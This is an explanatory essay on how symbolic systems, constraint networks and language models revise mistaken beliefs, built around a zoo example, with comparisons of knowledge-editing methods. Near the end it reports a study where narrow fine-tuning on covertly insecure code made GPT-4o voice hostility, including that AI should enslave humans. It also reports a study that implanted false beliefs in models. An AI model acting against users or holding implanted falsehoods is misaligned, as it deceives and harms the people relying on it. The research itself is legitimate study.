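Suppose no keeper reports on whether Tweety flies. "Tweety flies" stays "in" under Doyle's scheme and has a non-empty label under de Kleer's. It is true in every repair, since the knowledge base contains no contradiction to repair. The dependency records show what follows from "every bird flies", but give no reason to suspect that rule.

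Someone who knows about the zoo can still find the error by checking the program's conclusions. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, in the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, describes a method that requires no knowledge of how the program works. It starts from a conclusion the person knows is false and finds the rule that produced it. The program then asks the person whether each belief the rule relied on is true. If one is false, the program repeats the process with that belief. If they are all true, the rule must be wrong.

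A keeper who sees the plan for Tweety's roof could use this method. The program derived the need for a roof from "Tweety flies", which the keeper says is false. It derived "Tweety flies" from "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies". The keeper says that Tweety is a bird, so the fault is in "every bird flies".

If Tweety were a tortoise entered as a bird by mistake, the keeper would have said that "Tweety is a bird" is false, and the program would have blamed that entry instead. The zoo's entries and the keeper's report fit both cases, but one more question to someone who has seen Tweety is enough to tell them apart.

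In the textbook's own example, a model of a house's electrical wiring has one rule that names the wrong switch. The program concludes that a light is on when it is off, and the user finds the faulty rule by tracing the conclusion back through four rules. The textbook also gives a method for finding out why a conclusion is missing. If the zoo deletes "every bird flies" and the program stops recommending a roof for Rob, the keeper can confirm that Rob needs one because he flies. The program then finds that none of its entries implies "Rob flies", so someone has to add it.

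Both methods depend on a person noticing that an answer is wrong or missing. Someone still has to check the beliefs against the world, but the dependency records can help them decide where to look, because a mistake in a belief that supports hundreds of conclusions would do more harm than one in a belief that supports two.

### Records for language models

Researchers are now adding similar records to systems built on language models. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) tested a program that manages the beliefs of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, without changing the model. The program tags each claim as coming from the model, a document store, an inference or the user. When a user corrects a stored claim, the program accepts the correction if the claim's confidence was below 0.75 or if a document supports the correction. It logs every decision, and it can report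 its own mistake only if the log contains a matching change.

The logging worked in every case, as the design guarantees, but the program was less reliable at deciding which corrections to accept. It accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones, so it could partly tell them apart. It also failed several tests that Cochinescu had specified in advance.

When the program measured its confidence by the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, that confidence was worse than chance at indicating which answers were correct. Checking whether the model gave the same answer repeatedly worked better. The choice of measure matters for correction, because a program that assigns high confidence to its wrong answers will keep them instead of revising them.

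The four tags also record less than Doyle's justifications. A tag can mark a claim as inferred, but it doesn't list the beliefs the claim was inferred from. If one of those beliefs turns out to be false, the tags alone aren't enough to identify which inferences to withdraw.

In *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, Martin and Van Durme (2026) keep a record of changes to a document. Their system uses a language model to split new sources into individual claims and compare each one with the document. It proposes adding relevant claims that are missing and flags claims that contradict the existing text. A reviewer can then see which facts would change as well as which words.

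They tested the system by adding information from other languages' editions of Wikipedia to English articles. Seven language models answered questions about the added information, averaging 29.5% accuracy with the original articles and 69.2% with the revised ones. Rewriting the articles directly from the source texts, without first extracting claims, gave 48.4%. Accuracy on questions about what the English articles already contained fell from 92.0% to 87.7%.

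The experiments had no human reviewer, so the system left out every claim it had flagged as a conflict. Martin and Van Durme explain that resolving a conflict means deciding which source to believe, and they call this an open problem. At the zoo, the system would flag the keeper's report and leave "Tweety flies" in the document until someone reviewed it. Even after a reviewer corrected the document, a language model that answered without consulting it could still repeat the old claim.

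## Knowledge held as many weak constraints

A language model can keep repeating a claim that someone has corrected in a document, because its knowledge is spread across many weights. Storing knowledge this way could also be a strength, since a single mistake should do little damage. The argument for this view starts from the difference between strict and weak constraints.

"Every bird flies" is a strict constraint, because a single bird that doesn't fly violates it. A weak constraint counts for or against a conclusion, but other constraints can outweigh it. If being a bird merely counts in favour of flying, a knowledge base can record Tweety as a bird that doesn't fly and keep the constraint. Virtual Labs' *Parallel and distributed processing*, an online teaching page, explains that a network of weak constraints need not fully satisfy them all, and that a "goodness-of-fit" function measures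 how close it comes.

### How a network settles

In the simplest networks of this kind, each unit stands for a hypothesis and is either on (1) or off (0). A connection between two units has a positive weight if their hypotheses support each other and a negative weight if they conflict. Each unit also has a bias, a number that represents any separate evidence for or against its hypothesis. If *aᵢ* is the state of unit *i*, *bᵢ* is its bias, and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight between units *i* and *j*, the goodness of fit is

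*G* = Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ* + Σ *bᵢaᵢ*,

where the sum over weights includes each pair of units once. Some writers call this quantity harmony. Others use its negative, which they call energy by analogy with physics.

Suppose the zoo represents Tweety with three units: "bird", "flies" and "roof". "Bird" has a bias of +6 because someone has entered that Tweety is a bird. "Flies" and "roof" each have a bias of −2 because most animals at the zoo don't fly or need a roof. The connection between "bird" and "flies" has a weight of +4, and so does the one between "flies" and "roof". A report from the keeper that Tweety does not fly adds −8 to the bias of "flies".

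| State | *G* before the report | *G* after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, flies, needs a roof | 10 | 2 |
| Bird, flies, needs no roof | 8 | 0 |
| Bird, does not fly, needs a roof | 4 | 4 |
| Bird, does not fly, needs no roof | 6 | 6 |

The four states in which Tweety is not a bird never score above 0, so the best state before the report is the one in which he flies and needs a roof. After the report, the best state is the one in which he neither flies nor needs a roof.

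The network finds this state without comparing all the possibilities. Each unit in turn adds its own bias to the weights of its connections with units that are on. It switches on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. After the report, "flies" has a total of −2 − 8 + 4 + 4 = −2, so it switches off, and *G* rises from 2 to 4. Without support from "flies", "roof" now has a total of −2, so it switches off too, and *G* rises to 6. "Bird" still has a total of +6 and stays on. Nothing else changes, so the network has settled.

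Settling always ends if the connections work equally in both directions and the units switch one at a time. Switching a unit on changes *G* by exactly that unit's total, so every switch raises *G*, and a network with finitely many states can't keep raising it forever.

In this example, nobody had to choose whether to give up "Tweety is a bird" or "every bird flies". The connection between "bird" and "flies" keeps its weight of +4, so a similar network for Rob still yields the conclusion that he flies. But the weights serve much the same purpose as an entrenchment ranking, and they have to be set somehow.

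The network can also settle in a state that is not the best one. Suppose the keeper is less sure and his report adds only −5. "Flies" then has a total of +1, so it stays on, and "roof" stays on too. The network stops at *G* = 5, although switching both units off would give 6. Because the connection works in both directions, the conclusion that Tweety needs a roof has become evidence that he flies. Doyle's truth maintenance system rules out this kind of circular support. Some networks occasionally switch units at random to escape such states.

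The network still gets Pip, the second penguin, wrong. If its only information is that Pip is a bird, its inputs are the same as they were for Tweety before the report, so it settles on a roof.

### Reading a smudged word

An influential early network of this kind modelled how people read. Psychologists had found that people identify a glimpsed letter more accurately when it is part of a word than when it appears on its own. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) explained this with a network that had units for the strokes that make up letters, for each letter in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Units that fit together excite each other. The word units inhibit each other because four letters can spell only one word.

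The units in this model are not simply on or off. Each has an activation, which can range from −0.2 to 1. The model calculates the net input to unit *i* as

*nᵢ* = Σ *αᵢⱼeⱼ* − Σ *γᵢₖiₖ*,

where each *eⱼ* is the activation of an active unit that excites it, each *iₖ* is the activation of an active unit that inhibits it, and *α* and *γ* are the weights. A positive input raises the activation and a negative one lowers it. Without any input, the activation drifts back to a resting level.

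McClelland and Rumelhart give an example in which W, O and R are clear, but the visible part of the last letter fits both K and R. The unit for WORK is the only word unit that matches everything visible, and its activation rises to 0.8. WORD matches three letters, so its activation rises at first, but competition from WORK then pushes it below its resting level. WORK also sends activation back to its letters, and after about four rounds of calculation this feedback lifts K's activation above R's.

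The network can also help identify letters in strings it has never stored. *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1986 book chapter by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, gives the example of YEAD with a second letter that could be E or F. YEAD isn't a word, but words that partly match it, such as YEAR, BEAD and HEAD, together support E, and no similar word supports F. The model behaves roughly as if it had rules of English spelling, although it contains none.

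This was good evidence that weak constraints can produce behaviour that people had expected to require rules. It was weaker evidence that the model correctly described reading, because McClelland and Rumelhart had searched at length for weights that would reproduce the experiments. McClelland also later acknowledged that the model failed to explain parts of the data that earlier models and simple Bayesian considerations explained easily.

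The feedback that makes K win also causes mistakes. If the letters were really W, O, R, R, perhaps in a serial number, the same visible strokes would still lead the network to K. People make similar mistakes. McClelland and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners heard the "s" in a recording of "legislature" even though a click had replaced it. They also note that people often misperceive unfamiliar objects as more familiar ones. A system like this may therefore treat an unmodelled case as the nearest familiar one, as the zoo's program did with Tweety.

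### Filling in what is missing

McClelland and colleagues argue that many everyday tasks require people to consider a large number of vague constraints at once. Their example of a child's birthday party at a restaurant resembles the problem of unmodelled cases. Someone who has never been to such a party can still infer that there probably won't be a game of pin the tail on the donkey, and can guess who will pay the bill. They can do this without a stored description of restaurant birthday parties because what they know about restaurants changes what they expect of birthdays, and vice versa. However, the example describes human understanding, and the chapter's networks were far too simple to do anything like it.

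One of those networks stores the details of 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. It has a unit for each person, connected to units for his name, gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. Ken is the only Shark in his 20s, so if you switch on the units for "Shark" and "in his 20s", activation spreads through his unit to the units for his name and other details.

If part of the description is wrong, the network will usually still find the right person, because his unit matches better than anyone else's. McClelland and colleagues call this graceful degradation. It is the opposite of brittleness, but it fails when an error makes the description fit someone else better. A true but incomplete description can fail in the same way. At a zoo full of robins, "Tweety is a bird" fits the robins better than Tweety because it leaves out what makes him different.

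The network also fills in missing details. In a test where it didn't contain Lance's occupation, the units for people similar to him became partly active. Those people were all burglars, so the network filled in "burglar" for Lance too. This was correct, but McClelland and colleagues point out that it didn't have to be. A similar network for the zoo's birds, with no information about whether Tweety flies, would fill in that he does, as a default rule would.

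### Explicit rules with weights

People can set weak constraints by hand, and the constraints can be easy to understand. McClelland and Rumelhart chose their model's words and weights themselves. McClelland and colleagues also describe a 1976 model of depth perception by David Marr and Tomaso Poggio that matches points seen by the left eye with points seen by the right. Marr and Poggio built two general principles into the connections between units: each point in one view generally corresponds to only one point in the other, and neighbouring points tend to be at similar depths.

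Markov logic, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, extends this idea to logical sentences. Each sentence in the knowledge base has a weight, and the probability of a possible situation *x* is

*P*(*x*) = exp(Σ *wᵢnᵢ*(*x*)) / *Z*.

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i*, *nᵢ*(*x*) is the number of cases in which the rule holds in situation *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum in the formula is a goodness of fit, so the most probable situation is the one that satisfies the rules best.

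Suppose the zoo gives "if *x* is a bird, then *x* flies" a weight of 2 and enters that Tweety is a bird. A situation in which he flies satisfies the rule in one more case than an otherwise identical one in which he doesn't, so it is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, and the probability that he flies is 88%. If the zoo adds "penguins do not fly" with a weight of 5 and enters that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that he flies falls to about 5%. Both rules stay in the knowledge base, and the probability that Rob flies is still 88%.

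When the keeper reports that Tweety does not fly, the program considers only the situations where this is true. No contradiction arises, because the rule about birds never excluded those situations. Raising the weight of a rule makes exceptions less probable, and as the weight approaches infinity, the rule becomes strict.

A person can read, check or delete every rule in such a program. A knowledge base can therefore be explicit without being strict, and vice versa. Even if weak constraints are better than strict ones, it doesn't follow that learned systems are better than symbolic ones.

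A program can also calculate the weights from data. If the program's only rule is the one about birds, and the zoo has 99 robins that fly and one penguin that doesn't, the best-fitting weight is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, which gives any new bird a 99% chance of flying. Adding nine more penguins lowers the weight to about 2.3 and the probability to 91%. The new probability is more accurate for the zoo's birds as a whole, but the program still applies it to penguins and robins alike.

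### Loosemore's argument

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that intelligent systems built from weak constraints would be much more stable than logical ones. He was responding to predictions that a powerful AI would follow badly written goals with disastrous results. That dispute is about an AI's motivation, not only its beliefs. A year later he published a longer essay on the subject and replied to its readers.

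Loosemore contrasts two designs. In "Canonical Logical AI", symbols stand for things in the world, and the system combines them into statements by logical rules. In "swarm relaxation", the basic units may have no clear meaning of their own, and they change their states to satisfy the weak constraints between them. As far as it concerns beliefs, his argument is roughly this:

1. A logical system treats its conclusions as final, even when there is good evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
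2. In a swarm relaxation system, a large number of small, independent constraints bear on each belief.
3. The system therefore has no single point of failure.
4. A belief that is badly inconsistent with the rest has most of the constraints against it, so the system corrects it.

Loosemore calls the attitude in the first premise the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He attributes it mostly to people who speculate about future AI, and writes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that the people who build real systems "put sanity checks into their systems all the time". A sanity check compares a conclusion with other things the system has stored. One would have helped the Project Halo programs, which calculated that adding an acid makes water alkaline. Loosemore describes a range of designs from rigid logic to swarm relaxation, where such checks are all the system does.

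His main evidence is that nobody has built a logical system with general human-level intelligence, while about seven billion people, whom he counts as swarm relaxation systems, already have it. This assumes that human brains work by weak constraints. Even if they do, it shows that such a system can be intelligent, not that it reliably corrects its false beliefs. People often fail to correct theirs, as Johnson and Shapiro remarked.

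Loosemore also acknowledged that nobody had built an artificial swarm relaxation system with general intelligence. Today's large neural networks are much more capable than those of 2015, but most of them calculate an answer by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, whereas his design keeps adjusting its units until all the constraints fit together. His claims about learned knowledge therefore apply to today's networks more directly than his claims about this settling process.

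In his 2015 replies, Loosemore conceded that weak-constraint systems offer no mathematical guarantee of correct behaviour. He thought such a system might be far more reliable than any system with a guarantee, but that people might never be able to prove it. McClelland and Rumelhart had the same difficulty on a small scale, since the interactions in their model were too complex for simple mathematical analysis and they had to study it through simulations. Even a proof that a network will settle does not guarantee that it will settle on a correct answer. Logical guarantees are limited too, since a consistent set of beliefs may still be false.

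How much harm a single constraint can do depends on the weights. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model, a stroke that doesn't belong to a letter inhibits that letter's unit with a weight of 0.15, while each stroke that does belong excites it with a weight of 0.005. There are 14 possible strokes, so when one conflicts, at most 13 can match, and their combined excitation is 13 × 0.005 = 0.065. One misread stroke can therefore outweigh all the other visual evidence for the right letter.

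Independence is a harder condition to meet. Loosemore compared weak constraints to the molecules of a gas, where a small enough group has almost no effect on the whole. He concluded that concepts built from such constraints would not fail unexpectedly in unusual cases. One reader doubted that errors in the constraints would be independent. The pressure of a gas is steady because its molecules move mostly independently. In a wind, they also move together, and averaging over more of them doesn't remove that shared motion.

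### Independent and shared errors

Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Tweety flies. Each is wrong 20% of the time, their errors are independent, and the zoo accepts the majority answer. This answer is wrong only if at least three witnesses are wrong. The probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8%. If the witnesses always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong whenever any one of them is, which is 20% of the time. The other four then add nothing.

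Now suppose that a program needs five steps to reach a conclusion and that each step is independently right 80% of the time. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the chain contains an error in 67% of cases. The conclusion may still be true by luck. For example, the zoo may wrongly infer that a penguin needs a roof because it flies, when it actually needs one because of predators. Still, 67% looks far worse than 5.8%, which seems to support Loosemore's claim that logical reasoning is fragile.

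But the comparison is unfair, because it gives one system five sources for a single question and the other only one source for each of five questions. If a symbolic program also checks each of its five steps against five independent sources, each step is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the chain contains an error in 26% of cases. Errors would accumulate in the same way for a neural network that had to get five such steps right in a row.

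| Arrangement | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| One question, majority of five independent witnesses | 5.8% |
| One question, five witnesses who make the same mistakes | 20% |
| Five necessary steps, one witness for each | 67% |
| Five necessary steps, majority of five independent witnesses for each | 26% |

The improvement comes from redundancy, whether the system stores its knowledge as sentences or as weights. A program that keeps explicit records may even have an advantage, because it can check whether two reports came from the same source.

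Adding more witnesses doesn't correct errors they share. With 101 independent witnesses who are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion. But if every witness copies the answer from the same book on a random half of the questions, and the book is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong on at least 10% of all questions, however many witnesses there are. NELL's mistake about cookies was a small example of a shared error.

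### Logical systems can retract

Loosemore's first premise does not hold for the logical systems that researchers have built. Default rules, AGM revision and truth maintenance let a program take conclusions back. Loosemore himself notes that designers let logical systems retract knowledge and use degrees of truth.

Part of his complaint still holds, since these systems usually need a prompt to reconsider a belief. The zoo's program reconsiders whether Tweety flies only after a report contradicts its belief. A general rule about wings and weight could make it reconsider sooner, but someone would have to enter that rule, and a network would need an equivalent connection.

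Weak constraints have an advantage here because they let a system use clues that are only sometimes right. The zoo can't enter "heavy birds do not fly" as a strict rule, because swans are heavy and fly, but it can still use it as a weak constraint. Tweety's weight, short wings and habit of swimming underwater could together outweigh the fact that Tweety is a bird. The zoo might then avoid building the roof even without a category for penguins. It could get the same benefit from readable rules in Markov logic if someone thought of the relevant clues and recorded them. A learned system can pick up clues that nobody has thought of, if its training examples contain them.

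### A boundary that includes too much

Learned constraints may all share the same mistake, which is the strongest reason to doubt that they will handle unforeseen cases. Loosemore quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which someone trains a neural network to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones. Yudkowsky argues that even after a million training examples, the simplest boundary around the smiling faces might also include tiny pictures of smiley faces if none of the examples showed that it shouldn't.

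Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, replied that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could distinguish a smiley face from a human face. This is a reasonable claim about the whole system, which might contain plenty of other knowledge about people. But the classifier's own training doesn't correct the error, so the other knowledge helps only if the system compares it with the classifier's output and gives it enough weight.

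The same could happen to a network that learns which animals fly from photographs of robins, sparrows, dogs and cats. Feathers, a beak, wings, two legs and long tail feathers all go with flying in these photographs, so each gains a positive weight. Tweety, a penguin, has a short, stiff tail, but he has the other four features, so four of the five clues point to flying. Their agreement would be reassuring if they were independent, but the network learned all of them from the same few species, and they are wrong about penguins for the same reason. Testing the network on more robins would not reveal the problem, because the clues are right about robins.

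The photograph also contains evidence that Tweety can't fly, such as his flippers and heavy body. But no animal in the training set had flippers, so the network has had no chance to learn that flippers count against flying.

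## Correcting what a learned system believes

A network trained on robins and sparrows may predict that Tweety, a penguin, flies. Training it on some penguins can correct this prediction, but can also introduce errors about other birds, such as robins, because the same weights produce those answers.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly demonstrated this in 1995 by teaching a small network about a penguin. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) repeats the experiment and explains in more detail what causes the damage.

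### The penguin experiment

The network had already learned facts about eight living things: two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. It had an input unit for each of them and one for each of four relations, "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Given "robin" and "can", it switched on the outputs "grow", "move" and "fly". Between the inputs and outputs, each living thing produced its own pattern of activity in a layer of shared units. Training had made the patterns for the two birds similar because most of the correct answers about them were the same.

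The researchers then added a penguin and taught the network that it is a bird that can grow, move and swim. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned the new facts quickly, but it also began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they were penguins. Its answers about what birds can do became much worse. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do exactly what the penguin can. When the researchers instead mixed the penguin with the old examples, the network learned much more slowly, but it eventually got the penguin right with very little damage to its other answers.

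A simpler network with two weights shows why. Suppose it scores whether an animal flies by adding one weight if the animal is a bird and another if it has flippers. The score should be 1 for an animal that flies and 0 for one that doesn't. The network was trained only on robins, so its "bird" weight is 1 and its "flippers" weight is still 0. So it gives a penguin a score of 1.

The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to how much its input contributed to the error. A penguin is a bird and has flippers, so training on it lowers both weights equally until they add up to 0. The penguin's score is then correct, but the robin's has fallen to 0.5. Keeping robins in the training examples pushes the "bird" weight back up, so the "flippers" weight accounts for the whole difference.

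| Training | "Bird" weight | "Flippers" weight | Robin's score | Penguin's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Then the penguin alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Then robins and the penguin mixed | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Mixing works only if the input distinguishes the two animals. Without the "flippers" input, no value of the "bird" weight could produce 1 for the robin and 0 for the penguin. In the 1995 experiment, the penguin had its own input unit, so the researchers had already given the network the category that the zoo's knowledge base lacks.

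Researchers call the loss of old knowledge catastrophic interference. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found a more extreme case in 1989. They trained a network on a list of arbitrary word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then on a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as "banana" for "locomotive". The network forgot almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second. People who learn two such lists can still recall more than half of the first.

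The damage depends on how well the new information fits what the network has already learned. McClelland and colleagues describe the same experiment with a typical bird (a "cardinal") and a typical fish (a "trout"). The network learned both quickly, without any mixing, and lost little of its older knowledge. It only had to connect the new input unit to a pattern it already used for birds or fish, and it used those connections for no other animal.

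"Is a bird" pulls the penguin's pattern towards the birds, and "can swim" pulls it towards the fish, so it ends up in between. To get the right answers from that pattern, the network has to change the connections between the patterns and the outputs. All the animals share these connections, so the change can also alter the answers for other animals. This is a problem for corrections, because people usually need to correct a system about things that don't fit what it has learned.

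Repeating all the old examples whenever a new one is added would be slow. McClelland and colleagues show, using a simplified type of network, that repeating only the old examples most similar to the new one can be enough. For the penguin, this means other animals, not trees and flowers. Someone still has to work out which old knowledge is at risk.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing tries to change a large language model's answer about one chosen fact, such as who a country's prime minister is, without changing anything else. The alternative, retraining the model on all its old data, is impractical every time such a fact changes.

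The simplest method is fine-tuning, which here means training the finished model a little more on a sentence that states the new fact. Other methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to the weights in a few selected layers. MEND uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to modify the change that ordinary training would make before applying it to the model. The main alternative to changing the weights is to put the new fact in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question.

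An edit has to pass three tests. The model should give the new answer to questions about the edited fact, however they are worded. Answers that depend on the fact should change too; researchers call this the ripple effect. All other answers should stay the same.

RippleEdits, a set of test questions that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, covers both ripple effects and damage. Suppose someone edits a model so that it names Maya as a new keeper for Tweety. The six types of question in RippleEdits would look like this:

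| Type | Example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which birds does Maya look after? | Should include Tweety |
| Compositionality I | Where was Tweety's new keeper born? | Should be Maya's birthplace |
| Compositionality II | Who is the new keeper of the bird next door to Rob? (This is Tweety.) | Should be Maya |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the new keeper of the zoo's oldest penguin? (This is also Tweety.) | Should be Maya |
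| Forgetfulness | Who were Tweety's keepers already? | Should stay the same |
| Relation specificity | Where does Tweety live? | Should stay the same |

In early experiments, edited models could usually repeat the new fact, but their answers to related questions rarely changed to match. Putting the fact in the prompt often worked better.

Some of the apparent successes also came from questions that were too easy. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) point out in *PropMEND* that the answers to about a third of the questions in their RippleEdits test set appear word for word in the edit, so they scored those questions separately. "Who is the new keeper of the bird next door to Rob?" is one of these, since a model that has learned to repeat "Maya" will get it right.

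Their own method, PropMEND, is a version of MEND with a different training goal. MEND's hypernetwork learns to make changes that let the model answer rewordings of the edited fact, while PropMEND's learns to make changes that let it answer questions whose answers follow from that fact. They tested it on a small Llama model with about one billion weights. The last column of the table shows accuracy on questions whose answers should not change and do not appear in the edit.

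| Method | Follow-up questions, answer in the edit | Follow-up questions, answer not in the edit | Questions the edit should not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Further training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |

Further training taught the model to repeat the new fact but not to use it, and did the most damage. PropMEND did much better than the other editing methods, though it only matched the prompt on the harder follow-up questions. Its score in the last column is higher than the unedited model's, so a lack of damage can't fully explain it. Practice on this type of question probably improved the model's answers.

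A score of 22.4% may also underestimate how well edits spread. If a model has never learned who the new prime minister's siblings are, it can't name them, however good the edit was. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a second test that relies on well-known facts. It introduces a fictional man who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model then has to answer questions such as which currency his country of birth uses.

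PropMEND answered 64.0% of these questions correctly when its hypernetwork had been trained on the same countries and kinds of question. The best other editing method scored 16.0%. When both the entities and the relations in the questions were new to the hypernetwork, PropMEND's score fell to 17.7%, while putting the fact in the prompt gave 51.9%.

Liu and colleagues then made the hypernetwork about twenty times larger and gave it more than seven times as many training examples. This raised its score on the familiar material to 98.5%, but it scored only 17.8% on the unfamiliar material. The hypernetwork seems to have learned how particular kinds of facts spread rather than how to work out the consequences of any new fact.

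Later studies used larger models. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared several methods on RippleEdits using a model with seven billion weights. Looking up the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 0.438, while three methods that change or add weights scored between 0.142 and 0.168.

Another approach is to edit a fact together with its neighbours. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% improvement over the strongest earlier method on questions that take two to four steps. The gain was largest for four-step questions, at 15.8%. But the test counted an edit as successful if it made the new answer more probable than the old one, even if the model would have given a third answer. The researchers also gave every method a list of the other facts in each chain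 that had to change, and making that list would be most of the work at the zoo.

### Knowing a fact without using it

If you teach a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan, it will answer correctly when you ask about her citizenship. But if you ask who her country's head of state is, it may name the head of state of her old country. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied this failure in three models with seven or eight billion weights each.

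After fine-tuning, the models could repeat the new fact 97–100% of the time. They also gave the second fact they needed, such as who Japan's head of state is, in 86–91% of cases. Yet they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that required combining the two. They got only 51–54% of the same kind of question right when they used facts from their original training, so combining facts was already difficult, but the edit made it much harder.

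Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the wrong part of the calculation. A language model processes a question in a series of layers. In the middle layers, it starts to use the phrase "her country" to look up the head of state, but fine-tuning mostly affects the later layers, which produce the words of the answer. By the time the edited model reaches the word "Japan", it has already started looking up the old country's head of state.

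To test this, Shi recorded a model's activity pattern as it processed the new country's name in an ordinary sentence. He then copied this pattern into the middle layers at the point where the model processed "her country", and changed nothing else. In one of the models, this raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned versions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Accuracy never exceeded 20% when he copied in the pattern for the old country or an unrelated one. The model could therefore do the second step if it received the right country early enough in its layers.

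*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis and proposes writing the same fact into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th, so that a copy is available whenever the model needs it. However, anyone who corrects the fact again may have to find and change every copy.

Shi instead trains the model so that "her country" produces nearly the same pattern as "Japan". With this method, the three models answered 62–71% of the combined questions correctly, more than they did for facts from their original training.

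All these questions required an immediate answer. A model that can write out its reasoning could first write that the woman is a citizen of Japan, and then look up Japan's head of state. It would only need to repeat the new fact, which fine-tuned models do very well. The problem may therefore be less serious for models that reason in writing before they answer, though these experiments didn't test that.

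### Which other answers should change

To test ripple effects, someone has to decide which answers should change after an edit. AGM uses a ranking of beliefs to make this choice, while in model editing research it is usually made by whoever writes the test questions. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems, which concern how to define the task, how to build good tests, and whether language models have beliefs that can be edited at all.

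Their standard for a good edit is what a rational Bayesian agent would believe after learning the same thing. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that Tweety is a bird that flies, 9% that he is a flightless bird, and 1% that he isn't a bird. It then learns that he doesn't fly. This rules out the first possibility, so the probability that he is a flightless bird rises to 90%, and the probability that he isn't a bird rises to 10%.

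The model's confidence that Tweety is a bird should therefore fall from 99% to 90%. A test that treats "Tweety is a bird" as an unrelated fact might count this drop as damage, although the evidence supports it. Hase and colleagues want tests to check whether a model's revised beliefs have the right level of confidence, as well as whether they generalise and fit together logically. They built a partly synthetic test dataset for this purpose.

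The right changes also depend on whether the old answer was a mistake or has gone out of date. After an election, the model should still name the old prime minister when someone asks who held the office last year. Each edit must therefore specify whether to replace the old fact or give it an end date.

A more basic question is what counts as a model's belief. Hase and colleagues ask when a language model is like a rational agent, a database, or a simulator of many agents. If it is like a database, an editor can replace one entry without expecting anything else to change. If it is like an agent, its other beliefs should change to fit the new one. If it simulates agents, it may correctly answer that penguins can't fly and then, in a story, write lines for a character who thinks they can, which is not evidence that an edit has failed.

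One practical approach is to test how far a new fact affects the model's behaviour. In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models held them. They checked whether the models used a fact when answering distantly related questions, whether they kept to it when challenged, and whether their internal activity resembled that for genuine knowledge. Facts added through a prompt or a direct edit to a few weights did badly on these tests. Training on many documents that treated the fact as true often worked much better, but not for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

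This is encouraging for correcting models because it shows that a correction can become more than a memorised sentence. But the study used false facts, so the same method can also give a model a mistake that persists under questioning.

### Changes that spread too far

An edit that fails to update related answers can still damage answers that should have stayed the same. Shi also asked the models about facts of the same kind as the edited one, such as other people's citizenship, using only facts the models had known before the edit. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models got only 26–42% of these right, compared with 65–83% of unrelated facts.

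This is expected from the penguin experiment, since the most closely related knowledge suffers most. Shi's method adds a training goal that keeps a few similar facts unchanged, much as McClelland and colleagues repeated old examples. It raised accuracy on facts of the same kind to 46–66%, so the models still lost at least a third of them.

Narrow training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

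Training on insecure code was not enough to cause the change. When Betley and colleagues used examples in which the user asked for the flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not become hostile on other subjects. Both sets of examples contained similar code but implied different things about its writer. The original set plausibly strengthened something more general, such as a tendency to act against the user's interests, which also affects answers on other subjects.

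The rule about birds in the zoo's knowledge base can give wrong answers about any bird, but someone who reads the rule can see that it covers every bird. By contrast, nobody could have found the model's later opinions about humans by reading the training examples in Betley and colleagues' experiment, because the examples contained only code.

### New information in a conversation

People can also correct a language model without changing its weights, by stating the new fact during a conversation. Facts in the prompt carry over to related answers better than most weight edits do, but they don't always displace a conclusion the model has already reached.

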